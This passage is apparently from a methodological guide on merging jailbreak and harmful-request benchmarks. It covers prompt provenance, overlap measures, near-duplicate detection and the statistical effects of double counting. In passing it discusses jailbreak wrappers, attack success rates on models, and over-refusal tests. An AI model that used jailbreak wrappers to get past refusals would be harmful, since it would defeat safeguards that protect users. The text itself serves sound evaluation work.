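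In another of Senn's examples, the double counting is harder to spot. A trial of antibiotics for ear infections had two long-course groups, with 178 and 189 patients, and one short-course group with 197. The meta-analysis entered the trial as two comparisons, with 375 and 386 patients, and so counted the 197 short-course patients twice. A benchmark report can make the same mistake without any copied prompts if it treats a comparison of models X and Y and a comparison of models X and Z as independent results, because both use X's responses.

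Senn thinks that quality checklists encourage double counting. On a popular ten-item list, six items concern finding or including studies, and none of the ten mentions double counting. The list therefore gives reviewers much more reason to add a study than to check whether its patients have already been counted. Senn does not estimate how common these errors are, but says that examples were not particularly difficult to find.

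### Where safety datasets get their prompts

Several widely used safety datasets share ancestors, and their makers usually publish enough detail to trace at least part of the lineage.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest record of where its prompts came from. Of its 100 harmful requests, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from the red-teaming track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), whose prompts later became part of HarmBench. The other 55 are original. Each row of the data has a field that names its source, so anyone can easily separate the old prompts from the new.

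Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a dataset of 313 prompts, 221 of them new. The largest groups of reused prompts are 35 from the DAN dataset and 25 from AdvBench. The team gathered the reused prompts from seven earlier sources, dropped those that closely resembled one already chosen, and tested the rest on nine models. They removed prompts that the models readily answered, because a test of jailbreaks needs requests that a model would normally refuse.

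*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 21,318 base questions. Of these, 5,885 came from public datasets, including 359 from AdvBench, 93 from DAN and 4,843 from two collections of conversations known as HH. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on about 500 harmful questions with answers wrote the other 15,433. Nobody had published those questions before, but some may closely resemble the ones used for fine-tuning.

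| Dataset | Prompts | From AdvBench | From other earlier sources | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 67 | 221 |
| SALAD-Bench, base set | 21,318 | 359 | 5,526 | 15,433 |

Two other datasets do not fit this table because their makers rewrote old prompts as well as copying them. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave nine people a bank of 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The nine were asked to collect ten prompts for each of 44 categories by picking suitable ones from the bank, editing them where necessary, and writing new ones where the bank ran short. Of the resulting 440 prompts, 26 are identical to an earlier prompt, and 75, presumably including those 26, have a word overlap of more than 80% with one. Xie and colleagues conclude that a substantial proportion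 of their prompts are new or significantly altered, which seems fair. But they do not give the number from each source, so an evaluator who wants to merge SORRY-Bench with AdvBench has to compare the texts.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of which Mazeika and colleagues describe as "modeled after existing datasets", including AdvBench and the TDC set. That phrase could cover anything from a light edit to a new request on the same theme, so anyone merging these datasets can't safely count all 200 as new or delete them all as duplicates.

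Leaving AdvBench out of a merger does not remove its prompts, because later datasets reuse some of them. If JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT both contain the same AdvBench prompt, merging just those two counts it twice, even though AdvBench is not on the list of sources. The published totals of 18 and 25 AdvBench prompts show only that the two datasets share between 0 and 18 of them. Finding the actual number requires matching the prompts themselves.

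The method of merging also affects how much the copied prompts influence the combined score. Suppose an evaluator combines AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and the SALAD-Bench base set. If the evaluator pools all the prompts, about 96% come from SALAD-Bench, and only about 4% come from AdvBench, including the copies in the other datasets. If the evaluator instead averages the four scores equally, AdvBench has a nominal weight of 25%. But its prompts also make up 18% of JailbreakBench, 8% of StrongREJECT and 1.7% of SALAD-Bench, so their real weight is about 32%.

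### Credited and hidden reuse

All five of these teams credit their sources, and building on earlier work is not improper. Chao and colleagues, for instance, reused old prompts partly to cover a balanced range of harms with only 100 requests. In a 2026 editorial on cancer research, *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues argue that several papers from one trial are legitimate if each addresses a distinct question and identifies the parent trial. They object when researchers present related analyses as if they were independent.

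A prompt that appears in three datasets enters a pool three times, whether or not the second and third teams cited the first. Citation matters for judging those teams, but in pooling it only makes the copies easier to find. In benchmarking, the greater risk is probably that evaluators never check for copies, since the source of a prompt is often recorded in an appendix or a column of the data file, and software that loads a dozen benchmarks will not necessarily compare their prompts.

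Reviewers have to infer hidden reuse from indirect signs. Chau and colleagues list signs that two medical papers share patients, such as related registration numbers, overlapping recruitment periods, similar sample sizes and common authors, but warn that no single sign is proof. Comparable signs for datasets would include shared authors, similar category names, and blocks of prompts in the same order.

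Odd prompts are especially useful for tracing copied data. Souly and colleagues point out that AdvBench includes a request for a plan for an "eco-terrorism attack" that would damage the environment, which mistakes eco-terrorism for terrorism against the environment. Two teams could independently write a request for bomb-making instructions, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake about eco-terrorism. If that request turns up in a dataset that doesn't mention AdvBench, the evaluator has good reason to check the rest of the dataset for AdvBench prompts.

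### Building a provenance table

Researchers who summarise several systematic reviews have a similar problem, because the reviews often cite the same studies. To track the overlap, they draw up a *citation matrix*, with one row for each original study, one column for each review, and a mark wherever a review includes a study. A provenance table for a merger works the same way, with one row per original prompt and one column per dataset.

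Tracing starts with the documentation. For each dataset, the evaluator lists every earlier source named in its paper, data file or code, then does the same for each of those sources until no new ones appear. The list should include sources that are not being merged, since two datasets may share prompts only because both drew on one of them.

The next step is to match the prompts. Prompts that differ only in capitalization, punctuation or spacing should share one row. *Comparative effects of CPAP and mandibular advancement devices in obstructive sleep apnea*, a medical overview, similarly merges duplicate citations and spelling variants before counting overlap. Finding reworded copies requires measures of text similarity.

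Each row then gets an identifier, the text of the earliest known version, and a mark in every column where the prompt occurs. It also helps to record whether each later version is identical, edited, translated or wrapped in a jailbreak. For example, Xie and colleagues produced 20 variants of each of the 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and translations into five languages, which added 8,800 prompts but no new underlying requests. Senn describes a similar case in a paper on birth weight, where the analysts treated rat pups from the same litter as independent animals. A French version of a request tests something the English one does not, so deleting it would lose information, but it should not count as a wholly separate request.

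Some columns cannot be filled in. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether any of AILuminate's confidential prompts appear in other datasets. Entering "unknown" is more accurate than leaving a blank, which would imply no overlap.

The invented suite has a simple table. As published, datasets B and C each contain the same 100 prompts from A in addition to their own. The counts given earlier, 150 for B and 100 for C, are what remains after removing those copies. The full table would have 850 rows, which fall into five groups:

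| Original prompts | In A | In B | In C | In D | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A, also in B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 300 |
| 300 others from A | Yes | – | – | – | 300 |
| 150 from B | – | Yes | – | – | 150 |
| 100 from C | – | – | Yes | – | 100 |
| 200 from D | – | – | – | Yes | 200 |
| **Total: 850** | **400** | **250** | **200** | **200** | **1,050** |

### Measuring the overlap

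Medical overviews summarise a citation matrix with a figure called the *corrected covered area*, or CCA. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, a review of dental reviews, credits it to Pieper and colleagues (2014) and gives the formula as

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}.$$

When the formula is applied to prompts, $N$ is the number of marks in the table, $r$ is the number of rows (distinct prompts, not a rate as in earlier formulas), and $c$ is the number of datasets. The numerator counts the repeats, and the denominator is the largest number of repeats possible, reached if every dataset contained every prompt. The result is 0% when the datasets share no prompts and 100% when they are identical. By convention, overlap is slight up to 5%, moderate at 6–10%, high at 11–15%, and very high above 15%.

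For the suite,

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{1{,}050 - 850}{850 \times 4 - 850} = \frac{200}{2{,}550} \approx 7.8\%,$$

which counts as moderate. That label is too reassuring, because the figure averages over the whole table. D shares no prompts with the others, and without it the CCA of A, B and C is 200 divided by 1,300, or 15.4%, which is very high. Adding an unrelated dataset has halved the figure without removing a single copy.

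Calculating the CCA separately for each pair avoids this. For two datasets, the formula reduces to the number of shared prompts divided by the number of distinct prompts. The CCA is 18% for A and B, 20% for A and C, and 29% for B and C. B and C therefore overlap the most, though neither is the source of the prompts they share.

Including a very large dataset also makes overlap look smaller. If AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SALAD-Bench were merged, the known copies from AdvBench would contribute only about 0.6% to the CCA, even though they make up nearly a fifth of JailbreakBench.

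The CCA also depends on what counts as a copy. If the makers of C had reworded the 100 prompts and the evaluator treated them as new, the suite would have 950 rows and a CCA of 3.5%, or "slight" overlap. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) investigates how such decisions affect measured overlap in medicine. An evaluator who reports a CCA should state the matching rule next to it.

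A citation matrix can also overstate overlap. *Aldehyde dehydrogenase 2 rs671 polymorphism and multiple diseases*, the protocol for a review of genetic studies, warns that this happens when two reviews cite the same study but take different data from it. The same would happen with prompts if one dataset used a request in plain form and another used it inside a jailbreak. The protocol also reports that Pieper and colleagues examined 60 medical overviews and found that only half dealt with overlap.

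How to handle a high CCA depends on what is being merged. *Personalized PET Imaging in Gastric Cancer*, an overview that did not pool the underlying studies again, treats the CCA as a measure of dependence between reviews, not as a count of patients entered twice. The same interpretation suits an average of published benchmark scores, but when prompts are pooled, every repeated prompt is actually double counted.

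### What the copies do to the score

Model X responds unsafely to 2 of the 100 copied prompts. Its responses are the same wherever the prompts appear, so the copies add 200 prompts and 4 unsafe responses to the naive pool.

| | As published | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 400 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| B | 11 of 250 (4.4%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| C | 14 of 200 (7%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| D | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
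| Pool | 93 of 1,050 (8.9%) | 89 of 850 (10.5%) |
| Equal average of the four rates | 10.9% | 12.5% |

The copies make X look 1.6 percentage points safer. They also shrink the usual standard error from 1.05 points to 0.88, so the more misleading estimate appears more precise. Averaging the four published rates doesn't avoid the problem, because the copies also lowered the rates for B and C.

An evaluator who removes copies must decide which dataset keeps the shared prompts. This choice doesn't affect the pooled rate, because each prompt counts once either way, but it does affect the average of the four rates. If B kept the 100 prompts and A lost them, A's rate would still be 2%, but B's would be 4.4% and the average would fall from 12.5% to 12.1%. Leaving shared prompts with the earliest dataset is a reasonable default, and the evaluator should adopt it before seeing the results.

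Copies can also affect a comparison between models. Suppose that Y fails 6 of the 100 copied prompts, the same rate as on A as a whole. After cleaning, X has 89 unsafe responses and Y has 90. In the naive pool, X has 93 and Y has 102. The apparent gap grows from one response to nine, even though the additional prompts are all copies.

The direction of the error follows from a short formula. Let $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ be the rate with each prompt counted once, and $\theta_{\text{extra}}$ the rate among the surplus copies. Since the naive pool is a mixture of the two,

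$$\theta_{\text{naive}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} = \frac{N-r}{N}\,\bigl(\theta_{\text{extra}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

For X this is 200/1,050 × (2% − 10.5%), or −1.6 points. The first factor depends only on how much copying there was. The second depends on whether the model finds the copied prompts easier or harder than the rest, which the CCA does not measure.

If the makers of B and C had instead copied 100 prompts from D, and X had failed 30 of them, the naive rate would be 149 of 1,050, or 14.2%, making X look more dangerous than it is. If they had copied a mix of 100 prompts and X had failed 10 or 11 of them, the rate would hardly change. The error bars would still be about 10% too narrow, because the effective sample size (the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision) would be no larger than before.

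In real lineages, whether duplicated prompts raise or lower the unsafe-response rate depends on how each team chose its prompts. Souly and colleagues kept requests that models tend to refuse, so extra copies will probably lower the rate if an evaluator uses them without a jailbreak. Copies from SALAD-Bench's separate "attack-enhanced" subset would raise it. To build that subset, the team combined base questions with various jailbreaks to produce about 240,000 candidates, then kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe responses from the most models.

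JailbreakBench provides some direct evidence of how double counting affects scores. Chao and colleagues tested four attacks on four models and reported success rates separately for new prompts and for old ones from TDC and AdvBench. Twelve of the 16 combinations of attack and model had at least one success. In eight of those, the success rate was lower on the new prompts than on either group of old ones, and in the other four it fell between the two. For example, one attack on GPT-4 succeeded with 73% of the new prompts, 81% of those from TDC and 89% of those from AdvBench. Double counting the old prompts would therefore usually have made the models look more vulnerable. The individual gaps are uncertain because only 18 prompts came from AdvBench, so a single response changes that rate by more than five points. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of harms in each group.

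A prompt does not deserve extra weight just because several teams have chosen it, since their choices are not independent. A team that searches AdvBench for material can only choose what is in AdvBench, and a later team that searches both AdvBench and StrongREJECT will find some prompts twice. The number of copies therefore mostly reflects how early a prompt was published and how easy it was to download. An evaluator who believes that certain requests matter more can count each prompt once and then openly give those requests a larger weight.

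## Finding near-duplicate prompts

A provenance table records only the copying that dataset makers documented. To find the rest, an evaluator has to compare the prompts. The methods range from a search for identical text, which takes seconds, to a person judging whether two prompts request the same thing. Methods that accept looser matches catch more duplicates but also produce more false matches.

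### Four ways to compare prompts

*Normalised exact match* compares prompts after removing differences that don't affect meaning, usually in capital letters, punctuation and spacing. For example, "How do I bake bread at home?" and "how do i bake bread at home" become the same string. Software converts each string to a short code, called a hash, and looks for repeated codes. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses this as the simplest of its three methods. False matches are very rare, but the method misses prompts that differ by even one word.

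Overlap measures tolerate small edits. They break each prompt into short sequences of words or characters and calculate the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of sequences found in both prompts divided by the number found in either:

$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}.$$

If the sequences are single words, "How do I bake bread at home?" and "How can I bake bread at home?" share six of their eight distinct words, so $J = 0.75$. The table compares the first sentence with this rewording and with two other questions.

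| Compared with "How do I bake bread at home?" | Single words | Word pairs | 8-character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I bake bread at home?" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "How do I bake fish at home?" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| "What is the recipe for a homemade loaf?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting words gives the fish question the same score as the rewording, although the fish question needs a different answer. Eight-character sequences give them different scores, but only because "fish" falls in the middle of the sentence and breaks up most of the sequences. The question about a homemade loaf asks for the same thing as the original but scores zero on every measure. A Jaccard threshold therefore means little unless the evaluator also says which sequences it applies to.

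Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight-character sequences to look for near-duplicates among the 200 chemical and biological queries in *FUSE*, their framework for testing dangerous capabilities. No two queries were identical, so an exact match would have found nothing, but 38 were redundant at a similarity threshold of 0.80. All 38 came from one of the four sources, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. The largest group of near-duplicates in that source had 12 members.

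Comparing every pair becomes slow as a pool grows, because 200 prompts make 19,900 pairs but 43,000 prompts make about 924 million. *MinHash* avoids most of this work. A hash function gives every sequence a pseudo-random number, and the software records the smallest number for each prompt. For any two prompts, the smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, and the two recorded numbers match only if that sequence occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore $J$. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each prompt a list of 128 numbers. The share of positions at which two lists match estimates $J$, with a standard error of about 0.035 when $J$ is 0.8.

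A further step, *locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH), divides each list into blocks and examines only the pairs that agree on at least one whole block. With 16 blocks of eight numbers, the chance of examining a pair is

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{16},$$

or about 95% when $J$ is 0.8 and 6% when it is 0.5. The software skips most of the unrelated pairs, at the price of missing about one in twenty of those with a similarity of 0.8.

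Overlap measures cannot recognise a request in entirely new words. For this, evaluators use a *text embedding*, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as a fixed-length list of numbers, positioned so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

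The cosine similarity of the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are much longer, and which prompts count as similar depends on what the embedding model learned to do in training.

Text matching can miss most pairs of prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a training corpus for problems equivalent to those in two coding benchmarks. They found candidates with embeddings, confirmed them with a language model, and tried standard text-matching methods on the confirmed pairs. No method caught more than 6.5% of them, and one that included MinHash at a threshold of 0.8 caught less than 0.1%. Text matching probably does better on safety prompts, since a one-sentence request leaves less room for rewording than a programming problem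 does. Embeddings also made errors, and only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates.

The last method is to compare what the prompts ask for. Two prompts can be tested by asking whether a full answer to one would satisfy the person who sent the other. People can apply this test to a few hundred pairs, and a language model can apply it to many more if someone checks its decisions. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their model's decisions with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model identified at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It did worse when one problem was part of another, missing 30% of such pairs in one benchmark and 17% in the other.

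Asking a model for a similarity score is riskier than asking it for a yes or no. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models score pairs of passages that differed in one altered sentence, from 0 to 100. All seven penalised an added negation most, then a changed name, then a swap of "and" and "or", but the sizes of the penalties differed, so a cutoff that works for one model may be useless for another. In one setting, 78% of GPT-4o's scores fell within a point of 25, 50 or 75, so moving a cutoff from 74 to 77 could reclassify many pairs.

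### Choosing a threshold

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, show how much a duplication rate depends on the similarity threshold. They compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench with one another, and likewise those in HarmBench, counting a prompt as duplicated if at least one other prompt in its dataset reached the threshold. In AdvBench, over 11% of prompts were duplicated at a threshold of 0.99, where prompts are almost exact copies. The share rose to over 45% at 0.95 and about 89% at 0.85.

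They note that nobody has agreed on a threshold for high similarity, so they ran the same analysis on equal-sized samples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample matched in size to AdvBench was unique. HarmBench had a far smaller share of duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

About 463 prompts, or 89% of AdvBench, had a near-duplicate, but removing the duplicates would shrink the dataset by less than that because one prompt from each group would remain. If all 463 belonged to one group, AdvBench would contain 58 distinct requests, and if they fell into pairs, it would contain about 288. An evaluator who wants to know how much a dataset will shrink needs the number of groups as well as the share of duplicated prompts.

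Comparison with maths problems also makes AdvBench look more repetitive, since maths problems cover many everyday situations while AdvBench consists entirely of short requests for harmful help. Texts from one field tend to resemble each other. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) raised its cosine threshold to 0.8 because shared terminology was inflating the apparent overlap. But shared subject matter can't explain most of AdvBench's duplication, because HarmBench also consists of harmful requests and has a much lower rate. Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data services and could gain from criticism of free datasets, but AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

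The dataset itself provides a closer baseline. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compares 420 newly written questions with three public benchmarks, and checks whether each question is closer to the benchmark than a typical benchmark question is to its own nearest neighbour. If it is, shared subject matter is less likely to explain the similarity. The paper also warns that another embedding model would shift the scores, so evaluators should use a threshold only with the model it was set for. Published cosine cutoffs for removing duplicates include 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, and they are not on the same scale.

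An evaluator can test a threshold on prompts that are known to be copies. JailbreakBench marks the 18 prompts that it took from AdvBench, so if the method fails to match them, the threshold is too strict. Those copies may be easy to find. SORRY-Bench provides a harder test with its 20 variants of each base prompt, and the evaluator can count how many of them the method links to the right base prompt. To find false matches, the evaluator must read a sample of pairs that score just above the threshold.

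### How builders clean merged collections

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyFlow*, describe an automated system that builds a safety benchmark from a pool of two million texts, nearly half of them from existing datasets. They found that around 30% of the prompts in each of four existing benchmarks were redundant, rising to 40% in AIR-Bench. Their system discards a prompt if its cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.75. They chose this threshold because the more usual 0.9 let too many similar sentences through. They skipped text-overlap matching because it would have taken too long on a pool of that size.

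The finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts, but would have had 46,534 without deduplication. The system introduced some of this repetition itself, because it rewrites prompts and translates them into eight languages before looking for duplicates. Most of the repetition had another source, since deduplication still reduced the final total from 37,386 to 21,368 when Zhu and colleagues turned off the rewriting and translation.

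Deduplication also widened the gap between the safest and least safe models from 27.6 to 33.4 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues treat a wider gap as a sign of a better benchmark, but it may only mean that the models differ more on the remaining prompts, which is not evidence that the scores are more accurate. The cutoff of 0.75 is also low enough that the system probably discarded some distinct requests.

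*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cleaned prompts pooled from seven sources, including HarmBench, BeaverTails, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. It put every prompt in one format, labelled by source, dropped non-English prompts and those of unusual length, and removed near-duplicates with MinHash and LSH on word-level Jaccard similarity. About 43,000 prompts remained. Its account of the cleaning gives neither the similarity threshold nor the number of near-duplicates removed, so readers can't tell how strict the filter was or which sources lost the most prompts.

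They also built a separate set from four other sources, including AdvBench and SALAD-Bench, to test whether their results held for unfamiliar prompts. The two collections had no sources in common, but some of the "unfamiliar" prompts may already have been in the main pool, because JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT reuse AdvBench prompts. Anyone who needs two independent collections should search for duplicates across both.

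### Similar prompts that measure different things

The most common false matches are prompts that share a template. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, merged several collections of maths and coding problems. They found that embeddings, Jaccard similarity and shared word sequences all tended to flag distinct problems as duplicates, for example because they began the same way. They settled on a cautious rule, removing a problem only if its whole text appeared inside another. This removed 27.2% of the maths problems and 7.5% of the coding problems.

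The same rule would work badly on safety prompts, because many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request inside a longer *wrapper*, such as a role-play scenario. The rule would delete the plain request, which is shorter, and keep the jailbreak. Wrappers also distort similarity scores, which are very high for unrelated requests in the same long wrapper and may be low for the same request in different wrappers.

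It is safer to store the request and the wrapper in separate fields and compare prompts on each field separately. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does something similar for attacks. It lists the components of each attack, ignores any that all the attacks share, and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the rest. An evaluator could likewise cut a common opening such as "Write a tutorial on how to" before comparing requests. The developer facing determined attackers needs several wrapped versions of the same request, but the company buying a help chatbot does not, so whether to keep them depends on the question set at the start.

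Translations share almost no words with the original, so overlap measures miss them. Multilingual embedding models can find many, but not reliably. *ALEE* (2026) tests these models on sentence pairs with small changes of meaning, and every model fails on some pairs. Average scores are lower on the test sets that include more languages with little training data, so duplicates in those languages are probably the most likely to be missed. A translation is worth keeping if the target includes speakers of that language. Deliberate paraphrases, such as the slang and misspelt versions in SORRY-Bench, show how consistently a model refuses.

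Safe prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones need the most care. XSTest, a test of over-refusal, contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process", a routine computing task, as an example of the safe kind. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs about the same event or institution, in which one prompt asks for an explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. The prompts in each pair have nearly the same wording but call for different responses.

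Similarity measures are poor at detecting reversed meaning. In small test sets, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that instructions with a reversed meaning had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites in new words had only 0.06. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine similarity at 0.96. A standard redundancy filter with a cutoff of 0.95 dropped the text with the opposite meaning between 20% and 90% of the time. Some embedding models did much better than others when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, but real prompts seldom meet that condition.

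Merging a harmful prompt with its harmless twin would discard a measurement, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a safety instruction raised one model's refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 59% to 78.5%, which is an improvement, but also raised its refusal rate on the safe prompts from 13.2% to 24%, which is a fault. An evaluator should therefore search for duplicates separately among harmful and harmless prompts, so that the software never merges one with the other.

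This only works if the labels are right, and copies of one prompt sometimes carry different labels. The first thing to check is whether the label describes the prompt or the response. BeaverTails pairs the same prompt with several responses and labels each response as safe or unsafe. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses these labels to collect safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. If someone merges only the prompts but keeps the labels, the labels will seem to contradict each other, even though they describe different responses.

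Other conflicts are real. Human annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) disagreed with the original label on 27.5% of the prompts they examined from WildGuardMix, in both directions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) merged samples from nine datasets and had three language models relabel all 32,460 under one set of categories. The models agreed fully on 20,133, and people decided the other 12,327. The rate of disagreement is high partly because the models had to agree on the type of harm as well as on whether there was any.

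Duplicates with conflicting labels can be deleted or relabelled. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui et al., 2025) merged seven datasets of software flaws and deleted 973 pairs in which the same code appeared as both vulnerable and fixed. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter, set aside samples whose safe or unsafe label might be reversed and had them relabelled. Relabelling suits a benchmark better, because disputed prompts are often the borderline cases on which models differ, and deleting them would make the test easier. A majority vote among the copies is a bad substitute, because later datasets may have copied the first one's label along with its text.

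### Removing, grouping and choosing which copy to keep

Removing exact copies loses almost no information, because a model's responses to identical prompts differ only by chance. One copy is enough, provided that the provenance table still records every dataset that contained it. Reworded, translated and wrapped versions can produce different responses, so deleting them loses information. The alternative is to keep every version, give all versions of one request the same group number, and either count the group as one request or adjust the statistics for the dependence within it. This requires extra runs of the model.

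Counting each group of near-duplicates once can change a score noticeably. Jin and colleagues kept all 200 of their queries but also reported results counted this way. They expected the repeats to leave the average unchanged, but counting each group once raised the share of queries on which Claude Opus 4.5 did not comply from 23.0% to 28.4%, and the share for Claude Opus 4 from 14.0% to 17.3%. Both increases are exactly what would result if the models had complied with every query in the duplicated groups. The repeated queries were apparently easy to comply with, so counting them all made both models look more willing to answer dangerous questions.

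An evaluator who removes near-duplicates also has to decide which version survives. Often the order of the file decides. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the software goes through the questions in sequence and drops any with a cosine above 0.90 to one it has already kept. Three harmless prompts show the effect of the order, with single-word Jaccard similarity and a threshold of 0.7:

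- P: "How do I bake bread at home?"
- Q: "How can I bake bread at home?"
- R: "How can I bake fish at home?"

Prompts P and Q have a similarity score of 0.75, as do Q and R, but P and R score only 0.56. If the software starts with P, it drops only Q, but if it starts with Q, it drops both P and R. Linking every pair above the threshold would also put all three in one group, even though P and R are different questions. Long chains of such links are common in large pools of similar prompts, so the evaluator should read the largest groups before accepting them.

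A fixed rule for which version to keep prevents file order, or a preference for a particular result, from determining the choice. The earliest published version is a sensible default, as it was for exact copies. If publication dates don't identify one version, the evaluator should keep the plain request over a wrapped one, unless the question is about attacks. The evaluator should choose without looking at any responses, because keeping the version that most models fail would make the benchmark look harder, and keeping the one they refuse would make it look easier.

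### Reporting results at several thresholds

A threshold that is too strict leaves duplicates in the pool, which make error bars too narrow and skew the rates. The clearest sign is known copies that remain unmatched. If the threshold is too loose, it merges requests that differ, producing very large groups, groups that mix several types of harm, and categories that lose most of their prompts. Error bars don't reveal this problem, because they widen and make the result look cautious even though the mix of prompts has changed.

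The invented suite can show both errors. Suppose C's makers had reworded the 100 prompts they took from A, while B's copies remained exact. Suppose also that D consists of 50 requests, each in four wrappers, and that the loosest rule keeps one version of each request. The models respond to the copied prompts as before, and their rates on the remaining D prompts do not change.

| Rule | Prompts left | Rate, X | Rate, Y |
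|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 1,050 | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Exact match | 950 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Exact match and rewordings | 850 | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| Loose threshold, which also merges wrapped versions | 700 | 6.3% | 8.1% |

With 850 prompts, the models are practically tied. With 700, X looks safer by nearly two points, but only because the loose rule removed three quarters of D, the dataset on which X does worst. An evaluator could defend the 700-prompt result if they had decided beforehand to count each request once, however many attacks it appears in, but the result would be misleading if it were just an accident of the similarity setting.

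An evaluator should publish a table like this with every merged score, including results for at least one threshold above the chosen one and one below. The evaluator should also report the similarity measure, the embedding model or type of sequence, the number of prompts removed from each dataset, and the share of true duplicates in a hand-checked sample of pairs near each cutoff. If the order of the models changes from row to row, the evaluator should show which groups of prompts caused the change, so that readers can judge whether those prompts are requests for the same thing.

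## Counting how much independent evidence remains

After removing copies, evaluators still keep related prompts, such as translations, paraphrases and requests built on one template. A model tends to pass or fail related prompts together. For example, a model that refuses a request in plain English will often refuse it in slang too. The usual standard error treats every prompt as independent, so it is too small when prompts are related.

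### The design effect

Suppose a dataset has $n$ prompts in groups of $m$. An unsafe response scores 1, a safe one scores 0, and every score has variance $\sigma^2$. Two scores from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, and scores from different groups have none. The variance of a group's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

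Adding up the $n/m$ groups and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the unsafe-response rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The fraction is the usual formula for independent prompts, and the term in brackets is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling, and traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

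$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, a whole group counts as one prompt.

Suppose A's 400 prompts form 80 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between results in the same group. Model X fails 2% of the prompts overall, but if it fails one prompt in a group, its chance of failing any other in that group is $0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.98$, or about 61%. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.4$, so the effective sample size is about 118. X's standard error on A rises from 0.7 percentage points to 1.3.

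This changes how convincing X's lead over Y looks. X had sixteen fewer unsafe responses on A, a gap of four points, which is 2.9 standard errors if the prompts are independent. If both models' responses correlate at 0.6 within groups, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which chance could fairly easily produce. (Both figures ignore the fact that the models answered the same prompts, which usually makes a comparison more precise.)

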